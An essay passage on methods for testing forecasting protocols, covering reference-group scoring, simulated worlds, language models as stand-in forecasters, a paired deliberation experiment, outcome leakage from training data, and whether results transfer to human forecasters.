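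Another option is to score forecasts against those of another group, as the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did for its distant questions. ForecastBench, introduced in *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), compares forecasts on unresolved market questions with the crowd's later forecast. Another group's forecasts are the weakest substitute for outcomes when comparing methods, because they reward whichever method most resembles the one that group used. Suppose the reference group says 20% and the best possible forecast is 60%. Scored by squared error, a method that gives 25% will get a nearly perfect 0.0025, while one that gives 60% will get 0.16.

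*ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) avoids the wait for outcomes by asking about events in simulated worlds, which the organisers can run forward as far as they like. Forecasters found some quantities, such as technologies, easier to predict than those more exposed to disruption. A simulation can show how quickly a method's errors grow with lead time under known rules, but nobody knows the rules that govern AI progress.

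### Language models as test forecasters

Organisers can test many methods on the same question with the same language model, because the model can start afresh each time. This entirely removes differences between forecasters from the comparison. The same design doesn't work with people, because someone who has fitted a trend to a question can't forget it before trying another method.

Language models can also write the questions. Bosse and colleagues used them to write 1,499 questions on subjects such as regulation, markets and diplomacy, and to resolve them a few months later. Based on a check of 100 questions, they estimate that about 96% of the questions were clear enough to resolve and that about 95% of the resolutions were right. A human expert needed 13 minutes per question. At that rate, resolving 725 questions by hand would take about 157 hours, which is feasible for a funded trial.

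Such a test means little unless the models are competent forecasters. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report by the system's developers, claims that the system's performance on ForecastBench is indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. Good Judgment, commenting on a survey published in February 2026, wrote that superforecasters still led the overall ranking. Either way, the best systems are probably good enough for differences between protocols to show up.

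Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, ran the kind of paired comparison described above on 202 resolved questions from a Metaculus tournament. Groups of three models first made separate forecasts. Each model then read the forecasts and reasoning of all three and answered again. Some groups contained three different models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), and others contained three copies of one. The models in a group received either the same background facts or different parts of them. The table gives the change in the logarithmic score of the group's median forecast, with negative numbers showing improvement.

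| Group | Background facts | Average change | Standard deviation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | Divided | −0.022 | 0.237 | 0.18 |
| Different models | Shared | −0.020 | 0.117 | 0.017 |
| Copies of one model | Divided | +0.008 | 0.308 | 0.72 |
| Copies of one model | Shared | +0.020 | 0.194 | 0.14 |

Only one of the four changes was statistically significant, and it would not pass the 0.0125 threshold set by a standard correction for four tests. The different models might have improved just because they had a second try. The groups of copies also had a second try and didn't improve, which is partial evidence against this. The background facts made no measurable difference to the first forecasts, so the experiment couldn't test whether models benefit from pooling what they know.

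Pairing made a small effect detectable. With the standard deviation of 0.117, detecting a change of 0.020 with 80% power takes about 270 questions. If the separate and revised forecasts had been on different sets of questions, differences in difficulty would have raised this to almost 15,000 questions in each set.

### Leaked outcomes

Schneider and Schramm used questions that had already resolved, so they may have measured the models' memory instead of their forecasting. They say that all the models' training data ended before the questions were published, but they didn't test this. Paleka and colleagues warn that such cut-off dates are unreliable. For example, a version of GPT-4o with an official cut-off of October 2023 gave the date of a meeting in mid-November when it was prompted with a later cut-off. It may have guessed the date from earlier news, though.

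Outcomes can also leak through search engines, which return pages updated since their stated date. Old questions can reveal their own answers too. If a set contains only resolved questions and one is about whether an AI system will prove a certain theorem before 2035, the answer must be yes, because a "no" could not have resolved yet. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set had this fault. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) describes a test that restricts AI agents to an archive from the date of each question. The archive addresses leaks from search results but not from what a model learned in training.

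Even a faint memory of the outcome can make a model's forecasts look more accurate than they would otherwise be. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) models a leak as moving the forecast a fraction *w* of the way from its leak-free value to the true outcome, which multiplies the Brier score by (1 − *w*)². If a model would have given 40% to something that happened, its score without the leak would be 0.36. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 70%, cuts the score to 0.09, removing three-quarters of the error.

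If two protocols leak equally, the comparison still ranks them correctly under this model, but a leak of one half would shrink a true difference of 0.03 to 0.0075. Unequal leaks are worse because they can make equally good protocols score differently. They may occur when one protocol makes a model list similar cases, since this may also prompt it to recall what happened. If two protocols both have an honest Brier score of 0.20, but *w* is 0.1 for one and 0.3 for the other, they will score 0.162 and 0.098. This false difference is more than twice the size of the one the trial was meant to detect.

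The usual check for leaked outcomes compares a model's accuracy before and after its cut-off date. Zhang and Stadie applied a similar check to five leading models, using only questions that had resolved after each cut-off, and four failed. Models legitimately know more about the period near their cut-off, which produces the same pattern as a leak. Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone can't distinguish this legitimate knowledge from a leak. Analysts need other evidence, such as the accuracy of a similar model that can't have seen the outcomes, or a sudden change in accuracy at a known cut-off. Both require a lot of data. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), which studies economic forecasting, concludes that a macroeconomic series is too short for a comparison of accuracy with and without the suspect model. Many AI benchmarks have even shorter histories.

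The safest method is to ask only about events that happen after the models' release, freeze the forecasts and wait for the outcomes. When questions resolve within a year, the wait is short, so organisers have little reason to use questions that have already resolved.

### Whether the results transfer to people

A protocol that helps a language model may not help a person. A long form can tire or annoy people but not models, and a model told to use unaided judgement may extend a trend anyway. A discussion between three copies of a model lacks the different experience that three people would bring, because the copies share their training and probably their mistakes. Teams in the Good Judgment Project also benefited partly from sharing news over several weeks, which a single exchange between models doesn't reproduce.

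Models are therefore better suited to choosing which protocols to try on people. Organisers could use models to test twenty protocols on a thousand questions, then give the best two or three to human forecasters. The human trial would need new questions. If none of the twenty protocols had any effect, about one would still pass a test at the 5% level by luck.
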